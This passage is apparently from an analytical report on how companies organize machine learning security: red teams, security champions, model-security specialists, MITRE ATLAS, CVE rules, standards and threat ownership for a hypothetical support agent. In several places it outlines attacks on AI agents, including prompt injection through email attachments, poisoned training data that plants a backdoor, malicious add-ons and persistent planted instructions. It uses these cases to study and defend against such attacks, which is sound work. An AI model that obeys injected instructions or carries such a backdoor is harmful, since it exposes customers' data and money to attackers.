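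In each uncovered row, at least one team could do something useful, but it doesn't know about the threat or isn't assigned to it. The company could cover four of the five with methods that already exist:

- The model team accepts only file formats that can't run code.
- The security team adds the cluster to its list, and the platform team closes the network.
- The order system checks that each order belongs to the customer asking.
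- The payment system compares each refund with a returned order.

If the systems also recorded the requests they refused, the security team could see the attempts. Coverage would then be five out of six, even if the language model did not improve.

The refund check would stop this particular theft but leave the backdoor in the model, and the attacker's phrase might also make the agent give customers false information. Better coordination would reduce the harm and speed up the response, but the teams would still have no reliable way to find the backdoor before an attacker used it.

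### Failures where the expertise was available

Companies that employ many experts in both security and machine learning have also made these mistakes, so separation may not be the whole problem. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described flaws in model-loading code from NVIDIA and Salesforce, which both companies had since fixed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on an incident during the company's internal cybersecurity work in July 2026, found that safeguards OpenAI already used in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. These cases are a weak test of whether an integrated team would avoid such mistakes, because experts from both fields may not have worked on the systems that failed.

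OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer, is closer to such a test. Eykholt and colleagues examined its code in February 2026 and found that its developers understood the risks and had added many layers of protection. But its main session ran outside any isolated environment by default, usually with all the user's permissions. An attacker who got instructions into a file or webpage could, in theory, make the assistant switch off its security features. The permission rules were also so complicated that users could easily set them incorrectly.

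OpenClaw's developers already knew that broad access was dangerous, but they gave it to the assistant because it made the assistant useful. Anyscale likewise knew that Ray had no log-in, and it had considered adding one. A team with all the relevant knowledge can still choose a risky design, or leave users to secure it, particularly when someone else will suffer most of the harm.

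## Putting security and machine learning people in the same team

Companies can bring the two professions together without merging departments. A mixed AI red team puts security staff and data scientists in one group that attacks the company's own products. A security champion stays in the machine learning team and promotes security there. A specialist in model security knows both fields and helps whichever team needs it. Each arrangement makes someone more likely to recognize a weakness, but a different team usually has to fix it.

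### Who works on an AI red team

NVIDIA describes its AI red team, which attacks systems to test them, as a group of data scientists and offensive security professionals. Security staff can look for ordinary software flaws, machine learning researchers can test for evasion, poisoning and model stealing, and responsible AI staff can examine how a model might cause harm. NVIDIA prefers to have these skills in the same team or neighbouring ones. It reports that its security testers now contribute to academic papers and that its data scientists receive CVEs. This suggests they are learning from each other, though NVIDIA gives no measurements to support its claim that the gain in effectiveness is "undeniable".

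The red team also works closely with the people who secure NVIDIA's products. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024) lists twelve people from the two groups under the heading "One team".

*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes an AI red team with machine learning expertise that works beside an older red team with conventional security skills. The older team can help the AI red team gain access to internal systems, which some attacks on a model require first. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, says that many attacks, such as prompt injection, don't require a doctorate, and that an attacker's way of thinking matters most. A company without data scientists to spare could therefore start by asking its existing testers to attack its AI products, though they would probably need help to test for backdoors or leaks of training data.

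Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams in 2018, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). That date is surprising because Siva Kumar, a co-author of that paper, wrote with Microsoft colleagues in 2020 that they knew of no AI red team in industry except Facebook's. The 2020 paper may have counted only teams at other companies, in which case AI red teams were slightly less rare than it suggested.

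The Microsoft team began by looking for ordinary software flaws and testing evasion attacks on older kinds of models. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. It asks outside experts for help when it can't judge a model's answer itself, such as one about medicine.

### What red teams find in ordinary software

In one operation, Microsoft's testers examined a service that used generative AI to process videos and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't normally reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Finding this flaw required no knowledge of machine learning, but a tester who examined only the model would have missed it.

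Other attacks required both kinds of knowledge. In another Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injection to learn about an application's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

NVIDIA's testers have also found many problems in the software around models. In October 2025 NVIDIA said that one of the most serious recurring flaws in the systems it assessed was that they ran code written by a language model. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four common failures, all in ordinary security controls: too many people could use the agents, the agents could run almost any code, nothing limited which outside addresses they could contact, and they could read passwords and other secrets.

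Developers had most often tried to prevent misuse by telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, and had sometimes added a second model to check its work. The testers routinely got past both. This is a good argument for mixed teams, since the developers had relied on a model to enforce rules that security staff would normally enforce outside the model.

Fabian and Rosenblatt likewise report that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company puts a model into a product. But none of the three companies reports how many flaws of each type it found, and what testers find depends on where they look. Microsoft's team, for example, concentrated on application security in 2021. A team that receives a finished product is also more likely to notice a missing access control than a few hundred poisoned training examples.

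### Who has to fix what they find

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. This gives the testers some independence, because they don't have to defend their own design. Google's team hands over "attack narratives", which describe its simulated attacks and how well the defences worked. Its testers also keep a detailed log, which security staff later compare with what they detected. The comparison shows whether anyone would notice a real attack, which many companies have no other way of knowing.

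The video service's developers could install a newer version of FFmpeg, but a weakness in a model may have no such fix. Microsoft used what Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles" for its Phi-3 language models. Testers attacked the models, developers made changes, and the testers attacked again. This is better than a single test before release because it checks whether the changes worked and can catch new risks they created.

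Testers elsewhere have had less influence. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or closely with red teaming for generative AI. Eleven said testing began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delay. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the testers should let the defenders win. Another tester's group found that it could pause the sensors supplying an AI weather forecasting system. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw, and angry managers ordered the testers to stop.

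Many of the testers also had little standing in their organizations. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Employees in that position will struggle to get a product delayed because of a weakness they discover.

The interviews also show a disadvantage of having testers work closely with developers. One interviewee said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for flaws related to that training, which the defenders were already prepared for. A manager told another tester to avoid attacks that had appeared online because the manager assumed the engineers had fixed them. A red team should check such assumptions, and Ren and colleagues suggest involving people from outside the organization,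 who are less likely to share the developers' expectations.

These interviews can't show how common such pressure is. Five of the participants were university researchers, and the study included only people whose work concerned harm to users. It excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile manufacturing. But a manager who resists a late finding about harmful content would have the same reasons to resist a late finding about security.

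### Two kinds of testing under one name

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a Prussian army war game of 1812 in which red pieces represented the enemy. Security staff later adopted the term for simulated attacks on computer systems. NVIDIA dates the red teaming of language models to 2023 and describes a study of people who do it, including hobbyists and artists as well as security professionals.

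Much of this newer work tests for harmful content, such as hate speech, instructions for crimes or bad advice to someone in distress. The user who receives it may have no hostile intent. Security testers check whether an attacker can steal data, take control of a system or make a model fail. The two kinds of testing overlap when someone tricks a model into breaking its rules, but otherwise they can require quite different people and methods.

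Microsoft's team does both, and it has increasingly tested for harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations in detail. Four tested whether models would give instructions for illegal acts, help to automate scams, respond badly to distressed users or produce images with gender stereotypes. The fifth was the FFmpeg case. None of the five involved poisoned training data, a backdoor or a stolen model. The team used prompt injection to extract private data in other operations, so these five may not represent all its work.

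Other companies divide the work differently. Harang calls ethics and fairness important but does not count them as part of security. At Google, a separate Trust and Safety team tests for abusive content and shares what it learns with the AI red team. Two companies could therefore both say they have an AI red team even if only one tests for attacks on its models.

Some red teaming consists largely of running a fixed set of prompts. Two well-known datasets designed to provoke unsafe answers are AdvBench, with 500 adversarial prompts, and HarmBench, with about 2,400 test cases. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who create or evaluate such datasets. The practitioners' academic backgrounds influenced whether they treated red teaming as open-ended exploration or as a classification task.

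A fixed dataset lets a company compare models and repeat its tests easily, but someone must decide which harms to include. An email assistant could refuse every harmful prompt in the dataset and still forward private messages if a stranger's email contained instructions to do so.

A company may choose a narrow test because that is all a regulator requires. One person interviewed by Ren and colleagues received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would use them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would target the worst.

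Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", which looks protective but achieves little. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. Managers who see "red team: completed" in a report may assume that someone has tested for poisoning, even if no one has. Testers can make this mistake less likely by listing the attacks they didn't try.

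Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming examines finished models and neglects the systems and people around them. This criticism fits testing with fixed prompts better than it fits the work of Microsoft's team, which recommends attacking whole systems. Majumdar and colleagues want mixed teams to ask critical questions at seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. They also want companies to rank and track each finding, fix the important ones and check that the fixes don't cause new problems.

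Involving testers earlier would help with some threats that late testing misses. For instance, while a company is still choosing data for its customer-support agent, a tester could ask who can add conversations to the public collection. But a red team that already has a hundred products to test would need many more people to follow each one through seven stages. Majumdar and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they acknowledge that methods from ordinary security may not fully transfer to AI.

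### Security champions

Security champions can take part in a project from its first planning meeting. They raise questions, explain risks to colleagues and bring in the security team when necessary, but they don't normally produce a formal report. Their colleagues still have to change the data, the model or the schedule.

Mink and colleagues recommend that companies hire champions or encourage existing staff to take on the role with training, support and rewards. They write that champions "have been proven effective" in software engineering at raising awareness, improving communication with security teams and getting developers to adopt protections. They cite a 2018 study by Tyler Thomas and colleagues of application security experts' views, and a 2021 study by Mohammad Tahaei and colleagues of privacy champions' motivations, strategies and challenges. Such studies can explain how champions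 influence a team, but "proven" is probably too strong, because showing that champions make software safer would require comparing flaws or attacks in teams with and without them.

The results may also transfer poorly to machine learning. Many of the software developers in earlier research knew about common vulnerabilities and how to fix them, but most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed didn't understand at least one of the attacks on models. A champion may have no standard protection to recommend for a model, and Mink and colleagues acknowledge that champions may lack the expertise or resources to build a protection themselves.

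Depending on volunteers is also risky if they have no time set aside for the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. In the earlier studies, this work often depended on individual advocates, and some developers discovered biases in their models by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more formal procedures and specialized jobs. Regulation and public pressure may have caused much of this shift, but the shift suggests that companies need not rely on volunteers indefinitely.

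### A specialist in model security

Because champions may not know how to build a defence, Mink and colleagues also recommend a dedicated role for someone who does. A head of AI security, a common title at very large companies, may not have that skill. The specialist could join a project during planning and stay until release, as Microsoft's "security buddies" did for ordinary software. During that time, the specialist could write the threat model with the machine learning team, recommend defences and supply tests, which the team would have to run after each retraining. Whoever is accountable for the product would still have to accept any loss of accuracy from the defences.

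The most relevant evidence that Mink and colleagues cite is a 2020 survey of app developers by Charles Weir and colleagues, which found that involving security experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates. Fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to an expert. However, companies that employ experts may care more about security anyway, and frequent updates don't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks.

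Cost is a serious obstacle, even for a company that needs only one specialist. If the bank that stood to lose $2 million from an attack on its fraud detector hired a specialist for $300,000 a year, that person would have to lower the yearly chance of a successful attack by 15 percentage points to justify the salary. If the specialist protected ten equally valuable models, a reduction of 1.5 points for each would be enough. The role therefore makes more sense for a company with many exposed models than for one that uses machine learning to forecast demand for spare parts.

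Mink and colleagues suggest that companies unable to afford a specialist could instead have someone on the security team who understands machine learning better than the rest of the team. That person could at least recommend simpler measures, such as removing sensitive information from training data.

Hiring an expert can also lead everyone else to stop thinking about security. As evidence of this risk, Mink and colleagues cite the 2018 study by Thomas and colleagues and a 2017 study of a software development group by Andreas Poller and colleagues. The risk seems at least as likely in machine learning, where several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed already considered security somebody else's job. A data engineer who knows that a specialist will review the model may check the training data less carefully, even though the specialist never sees the individual examples.

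For this reason, Mink and colleagues want developers to share the work, with specific security tasks and reserved time to do them. A company could also ask the specialist to teach engineers how to run the tests, so the engineers see the failures themselves.

### The three arrangements applied to a support agent

The table shows how each arrangement might deal with the five uncovered threats to the customer-support agent, assuming that the red team arrives shortly before launch and that the champion and the specialist take part from the start.

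| Threat | Mixed red team | Champion in the model team | Model security specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned conversations plant a backdoor | Probably misses it, because nobody knows the phrase | May ask who wrote the public conversations | Could compare models trained with and without them |
| A downloaded model file runs hidden code | Arrives after an engineer has opened the file | Can persuade colleagues to use a safer format | Can check files and recommend a format |
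| Strangers use the training cluster | Finds it only if the test includes training systems | Can tell the security team that the cluster exists | Can ask the platform team to close the network |
| A customer obtains someone else's order details | Probably finds it | May not think of it | Can ask for an ownership check in the order system |
| Hidden text in an attachment triggers a refund | Probably finds it | May know the risk but not a defence | Can recommend limits on refunds |

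Champions and red teams complement each other in this example. A champion can influence decisions about data and files that the red team would see too late. The red team can then test the finished product without relying on what its developers say. The specialist could help with all five threats but would cost more than a champion and might have many other projects. The platform team would still have to close the network and add the checks on orders and refunds.

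### Evidence that these arrangements work

None of these studies compares the security of a company's models before and after the company created a red team, appointed champions or hired a specialist. Experiments are rare even in the wider research on responsible AI. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. One study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Their answers are evidence of changing attitudes, but they don't isolate the effect of any particular change in a company's structure.

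To measure improvement, a company could plant harmless weaknesses in test versions of its products, such as a backdoor that makes a model give an obviously wrong answer. Researchers could then record how many the teams found, and how long the fixes took, before and after the company appointed champions. They would need to do the same with similar teams that had no champions, since both groups might improve as their tools got better. Counting reported flaws would be a poor measure. A company that creates a red team will probably record more flaws in the first year simply because someone has started looking.

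## Shared catalogues, development rules and written divisions of responsibility

A company can also keep its teams as they are and make it easier for them to work together. It can adopt a shared catalogue of attacks so both professions use the same names, follow development rules that schedule security checks, and write down who must carry out those checks. This costs less than hiring a specialist, but it works only if busy people read the documents and act on them.

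### Names for attacks

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of known methods for attacking machine learning systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that they wrote it mainly for security analysts. They gave it the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary attacks, so analysts wouldn't have to learn a new framework. Each column is headed by a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it, and lists the techniques for achieving it.

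The matrix listed phishing and other ordinary techniques beside attacks on models because Microsoft had found that attackers combined them. Microsoft had also found that attackers rarely stole a model for its own sake, and that they went on to use the copy to evade the original. An analyst who notices someone copying a fraud detector should therefore expect that person to attempt fraud.

MITRE later expanded the matrix into ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. The training company EC-Council gives later totals of 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

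The September update also added a maturity level to each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that testers have made it work on a real system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in an actual incident. The levels separate the two meanings of "threat model" that Spring and colleagues described, an assumption and a finding. A security team with little time can start with the realized techniques.

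AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, which suits engineers choosing a defence. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the main risks to applications built on language models and put prompt injection first in its 2025 list.

The AI Defense Matrix helps a company find gaps in its defences. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, describes a grid of eight kinds of AI asset, such as training data and agent identities, and six activities: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The company notes which of the 48 cells it has nothing in place for. Zeltser and Yu combined two assets into one row if the same team and the same kind of tool would defend both, so the rows partly follow the division of work. For some cells, the company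 needs nothing new. For the servers that run models, for example, the matrix lists only generic incident response and platform recovery, which a security team should already know.

There are now so many of these documents that people have to translate between them. AI Defense Matrix's *Framework Alignment* matches the grid's rows to eight other frameworks and standards, including NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft organized around the same six activities. If a company's security team uses ATLAS and its machine learning team uses the NIST taxonomy, someone may still need to explain that two entries describe the same attack.

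### One email in ATLAS

ATLAS includes a case about an agent much like the customer-support agent discussed earlier. The consulting firm McKinsey had built a customer service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and Microsoft showcased it on its YouTube channel. According to *AgentFlayer*, by the security company Zenity, the company's researchers suspected a flaw in the design, so they built a replica and attacked it. The agent read customer requests from an inbox, and the researchers used prompt injection to extract data. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS record, lists 14 steps, 12 techniques and no CVE numbers. The attack on the replica shows that the design was unsafe, but not that anyone stole McKinsey's data.

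The table applies ATLAS to a similar attack on the support agent, in which a stranger emails an attachment with hidden instructions. The technique names come from ATLAS, and the lessons are illustrative.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Use to the model team | Use to the security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the hidden text | Indirect prompt injection | Test attachments as well as typed messages | An email can be an attack without containing malware |
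| The agent issues a refund | AI agent tool invocation | The agent's permissions decide how much harm a mistake does | Record every tool the agent uses |
| False instructions stay in its memory | AI agent context poisoning | Store the source of each memory | Deleting the email doesn't end the attack |
| The agent sends out a customer's details | Exfiltration via AI agent tool | Restrict where the agent can send data | A message from a trusted service can be a theft |

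The model team learns what an attacker would do after fooling the model, which its usual tests don't cover. The security team can place the attack in a format it already uses, and gets a list of events to look for. ATLAS also suggests mitigations, such as restricting the agent's tools when it is handling untrusted data. PromptRiskDB shows that ATLAS labels each mitigation with the stages of a system's life where it applies. Recording the agent's use of tools, for example, belongs to deployment and to monitoring and maintenance. The labels don't specify which team is responsible, so a platform team and a security team could each reasonably expect the other to keep the records.

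A catalogue also can't supply a defence that nobody has found. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to analyse four attacks on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. In one, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", a downloadable add-on. They exploited flaws in the download site to make the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. In another, researchers used a webpage to plant lasting instructions in the assistant, and could then send it new commands from their own server. MITRE pointed out that OpenClaw stored text from websites, users and add-ons in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each.

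MITRE listed the mitigation as still under investigation for three of the techniques, including escape from the agent's isolated environment and changes to its security settings. Researchers carried out or discovered all four attacks, so the attacks are better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they were doing.

Evidence that companies use ATLAS is mostly indirect. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 organizations that contributed to a recent expansion, including JPMorganChase, Siemens and Lloyds Banking Group. The project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and moved ATLAS to monthly updates. It also produced instructions for simulating attacks, beginning with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. At least one development project, OpenClaw, has a community-written threat model based on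 ATLAS.

Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends that software teams "assess" the catalogue, a more cautious rating than the consultancy's "trial" or "adopt". Based on the consultancy's experience, without measurements, it reports that teams lacking a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. MITRE reports how much it has added to ATLAS, but not how many companies use it or whether those companies stop more attacks. Appel warns that the MITRE and NIST frameworks require a level of training that practitioners often don't have.

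### What a CVE number can express

An ATLAS technique might work on many products, whereas a CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular one. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and the authority for a product is often its supplier.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, forbid a numbering authority to refuse a CVE number solely because a product uses machine learning. To qualify, the product must have a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Several other rules exclude many model failures.

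Under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method, such as a spam filter, should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. Every spam filter is imperfect, so most evasion gets no number. Authorities also should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available, which excludes filters a company built for its own use. This makes sense for a public list, since no other company could use the information, but the company then has to keep its own records of weaknesses in its private models.

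NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that numbers should normally go to the software that loads and uses a model. It compares a model to a database that an attacker tricks into revealing information one bit at a time. The database is working as designed, and the fault lies with the application that gave strangers so much access to it. NVIDIA would ask two questions before numbering a model:

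- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property?
- Would a number help users find and fix this model, or would it only repeat something true of all models?

For model stealing, the answer to both is usually no. Anyone who can query a model without limit can recover its function, and the application can impose a limit. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for a deliberately backdoored model, because the flaw is in one file and customers could check whether they have that file. The current rules likewise let an authority decide whether a product modified to be malicious counts as a vulnerability.

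NVIDIA's argument, which blames successful evasion on an application that fails to detect or limit hostile queries, is weaker when the model's whole job is to detect bad inputs. Attackers can experiment with an antivirus product like Cylance on their own computers, and no application around the model could recognize the malicious file, because that is the model's job. NVIDIA also supplies models, so it would receive fewer reports under its own proposal, although it supplies frameworks too and would still have to deal with flaws in those.

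Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that its AI working group was drafting a guide to when flaws should get CVE numbers. The group thought most problems arose in applications, not in the models themselves. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, notes that a supplier may be unable to reproduce what a researcher reports, because the same prompt can produce different outputs.

The table shows how the current rules would probably treat the weaknesses behind the support agent's five uncovered threats if those weaknesses were in products available to other companies.

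| Weakness | CVE number? |
|---|---|
| A published model contains a backdoor | Possibly, at the authority's discretion |
| A framework unexpectedly runs code hidden in a model file | Yes, for the framework |
| A computing framework has no log-in by default | Probably, unless the supplier has documented this clearly and users widely know it |
| An order system doesn't check who owns an order | Yes, for the order system |
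| Hidden text can change what an agent writes | Probably not, unless it leads to a further breach |

The rule on log-ins gives both sides of the dispute over Ray some support. Authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, which supports the people who reported the flaw. However, they may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, which supports Anyscale. The rules state that such cases need judgement and may lead to disputes.

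The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate list of types of weakness, has an entry for prompt injection. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces the entry and places it under a long-standing category for attacks that insert commands. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the notes to the 2020 matrix, explains that the problem keeps returning because attacks on models exploit limits of the learning algorithms themselves, whereas ordinary flaws belong to specific software or hardware.

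OpenClaw's developers similarly treat a report of prompt injection as out of scope if the injected text doesn't get past a security boundary. This saves them from answering repeated reports of a weakness that all language models share, but security teams at companies that use such agents could miss threats if they rely only on CVE records. MITRE analysed four attacks on OpenClaw and gives a CVE number for only one, in which a single click on a link let an attacker take over the user's computer.

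### Scoring a weakness and reporting it

A flaw with a catalogue number still has to be prioritized. Spring and colleagues showed that the usual severity score can be the same for a flaw in a model that steers a car and one in a model that sorts photos. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating the risks of AI systems, adds that the score can't include risks specific to AI or follow a model through its life. A model's weaknesses can change as its data changes, but people usually don't update the score.

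OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents that also defines who is responsible for the scoring. A company would use the result to help decide whether to keep an agent in use, limit its features or withdraw it. Limiting features is often the most useful option. For example, requiring approval for refunds above $20 reduces the possible loss if a support agent is fooled, without changing the model. Whoever sets that limit has to know both how easily the agent is fooled and what its refunds normally look like.

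A supplier that receives a private report of a flaw usually investigates, prepares a fix and agrees on a publication date. The CVE Program doesn't require this or any other disclosure policy, but it does regulate how flaws are numbered. If the supplier is a numbering authority, it has the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public, the supplier has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or doesn't respond, an organization that oversees other authorities must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have someone else assign the number.

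The rules recommend assigning a number to a flaw whether or not a fix exists. A company that sets deadlines for fixing numbered flaws will therefore have to accept a mitigation, such as a limit on refunds, instead of a fix for some models.

The volume of reports makes this harder. In July 2026 more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on flaws that AI tools find in software. Notes published by the CVE Program (2026) describe heavy workloads, duplicate reports and false alarms. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that at high volumes, identifying the right product or engineering team for a finding can be difficult. The forum dealt only incidentally with flaws in AI, but routing a report is likely to be at least as hard when the flaw is in a model. A researcher who writes "your agent gave me a refund for an order I never placed" could be describing a problem for any of the four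 teams that built the agent, and whoever reads the message first may see only a billing complaint.

### Rules for building a model

Development rules are meant to catch these problems before there is anything to report. NIST's SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adds tasks for AI to the agency's general framework for secure software development. It is voluntary guidance for organizations that produce models, build systems with them or buy those systems. One added practice is to confirm the integrity of data before using it for training, testing or fine-tuning.

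For the support agent, this would require the data team to look for tampering in addition to its usual checks, and somebody would have to ask where the public conversations came from. The team might still miss the poisoned conversations, but somebody would have asked about their source while the data was still easy to leave out.

Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards and datasheets, which some machine learning teams already write. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how it was collected. According to Appel, the existing standards leave out security, so an engineer who receives a model from another team may learn its accuracy but not which attacks it has been tested against.

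Suppose the datasheet for the support agent recorded that anyone could contribute to the public conversations, and the model card recorded that nobody had tested attachments. Both notes would be quick to write, and a platform engineer who read them would have good reason to put a check on refunds, even without knowing how backdoors work. The company might want to keep any list of untested attacks internal, since it would also be useful to an attacker.

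The difficulty is getting people to write the security section. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, although the site that hosted them encouraged it. Fewer than a fifth of the cards had complete sections on risks and limitations. In a 2020 survey of 146 software practitioners, the main reason for poor documentation was a lack of time, and a machine learning team with a deadline has the same problem. Appel's paper is a literature review with a proposal, so it offers no evidence that a security section would be completed more often. The platform team could refuse to deploy a model until the section was complete, so that the model team would have to write it to meet its own deadline.

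### Duties from governments and suppliers

The 13 principles in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, give duties mainly to developers (who create or adapt a model), system operators (who run it) and data custodians (who control access to data and its integrity). Because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, developers have to document where public training data came from and how they used it. They also have to treat a major update as a new version and retest its security, which would apply to many cases of retraining.

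The code is voluntary. In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, which it then developed into a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so a large customer could make this one binding by writing it into a contract.

A company that builds and runs its own agent holds all three roles, so it has to assign them to teams. The data team would be the custodian, the model team the developer and the platform team the operator. The security team has no separate role. This may be deliberate, since it gives the duties to the people who control the system, but a company that copied the roles directly would leave its security staff without assigned duties.

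Cloud providers publish "shared responsibility models", which divide security between themselves and their customers. In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security *of* the cloud, which includes buildings and hardware, and the customer for security *in* the cloud, which includes the customer's data and settings. Microsoft's version for AI has separate layers for the platform, the application and its use. The customer's share grows with how much of the system it builds, so a company that rents a finished assistant has less to secure than one that runs its own model on rented servers.

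These divisions correct the mistaken assumption, made by customers in the 2020 interviews, that the provider had made a rented model robust. But they don't assign responsibility within the customer's company. "The customer" may be a data scientist with a company credit card, a platform team or the CISO, and the provider can't determine which by publishing a table of duties. Ray's instructions to "platform providers" have the same weakness.

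Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Their makers must address, where appropriate, data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Few laws are so specific about machine learning. But the duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include a bank's model for judging a person's creditworthiness, but not systems that detect financial fraud. An AI support agent that issues refunds would normally not be covered either.

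The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can confirm the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act. The duty falls mainly on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider decides which of its employees will do the work. There is little evidence so far on whether companies that follow the UK code, the ETSI standard or Article 15 suffer fewer successful attacks.

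### An owner for each threat

A company could assign each of the five uncovered threats against its support agent to the person who can order the most effective available defence. In this example, the product manager decides what the agent may do and pays for wrongful refunds out of the product's budget.

| Threat | Accountable owner | Who does the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned conversations plant a backdoor | Product manager | Data team records sources; model team compares models trained with and without public data; platform team checks refunds against returned orders | List of who can add to each source, results of the comparison, and a signed decision to accept the remaining risk |
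| A downloaded model file runs hidden code | Head of the model team | Model team converts files; security team blocks unsafe formats | Inventory of files by format, and a record of a harmless test file being refused |
| Strangers use the training cluster | Head of the platform team | Model team reports each cluster; platform team closes the network; security team scans from outside | This month's scan, matched against the list of clusters |
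| A customer obtains someone else's order details | Head of the platform team | Platform team adds an ownership check; security team tries to get round it | Automatic test, run at every release, in which one customer requests another's order |
| Hidden text in an attachment triggers a refund | Product manager | Platform team limits refunds; model team tests attachments; security team watches refused requests | Test results, and an alert that reached an analyst during a simulated attack |

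Someone with wider authority than the data team should be responsible for the backdoor risk. The data team could reject the public conversations, but it can't judge whether the agent would be worth having without them. The product manager can judge that, and also bears the consequences of a wrong decision. The product manager is also accountable for the risk of hidden text in attachments, because nobody can make the agent immune to it and the main decision is therefore how much the agent may do unsupervised.

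Evidence that a defence works should look different if the defence has failed. For example, a company can check a ban on Pickle files by trying to load a test file, because the written policy would be the same whether or not anyone followed it. If the file loads, the ban isn't working. Evidence also has to be recent, because an engineer can start a new cluster the day after a scan. For companies that want a more formal check, MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* has an appendix of interview questions and answers for assessors.

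The CISO owns none of these five threats, although the security team does part of the work on four of them. The CISO's most useful power would be to delay the launch if a threat's owner couldn't produce the evidence. A senior executive would settle any disagreement. Stolen passwords, the sixth threat in the original table, would stay with the security team.

Even with these owners, the company would cover only five of the six threats, because nobody could reliably detect the backdoor. Naming an owner for it would at least prevent the company from assuming that somebody had solved the problem.

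The list would need an update whenever the agent changed. If the platform team later let the agent edit delivery addresses, a thief could redirect parcels, and no row in the list would cover that threat. A simple rule would be that nobody may connect a new tool to the agent until someone is responsible for each threat the tool introduces.

### Ownership by security, by the model team, or by both

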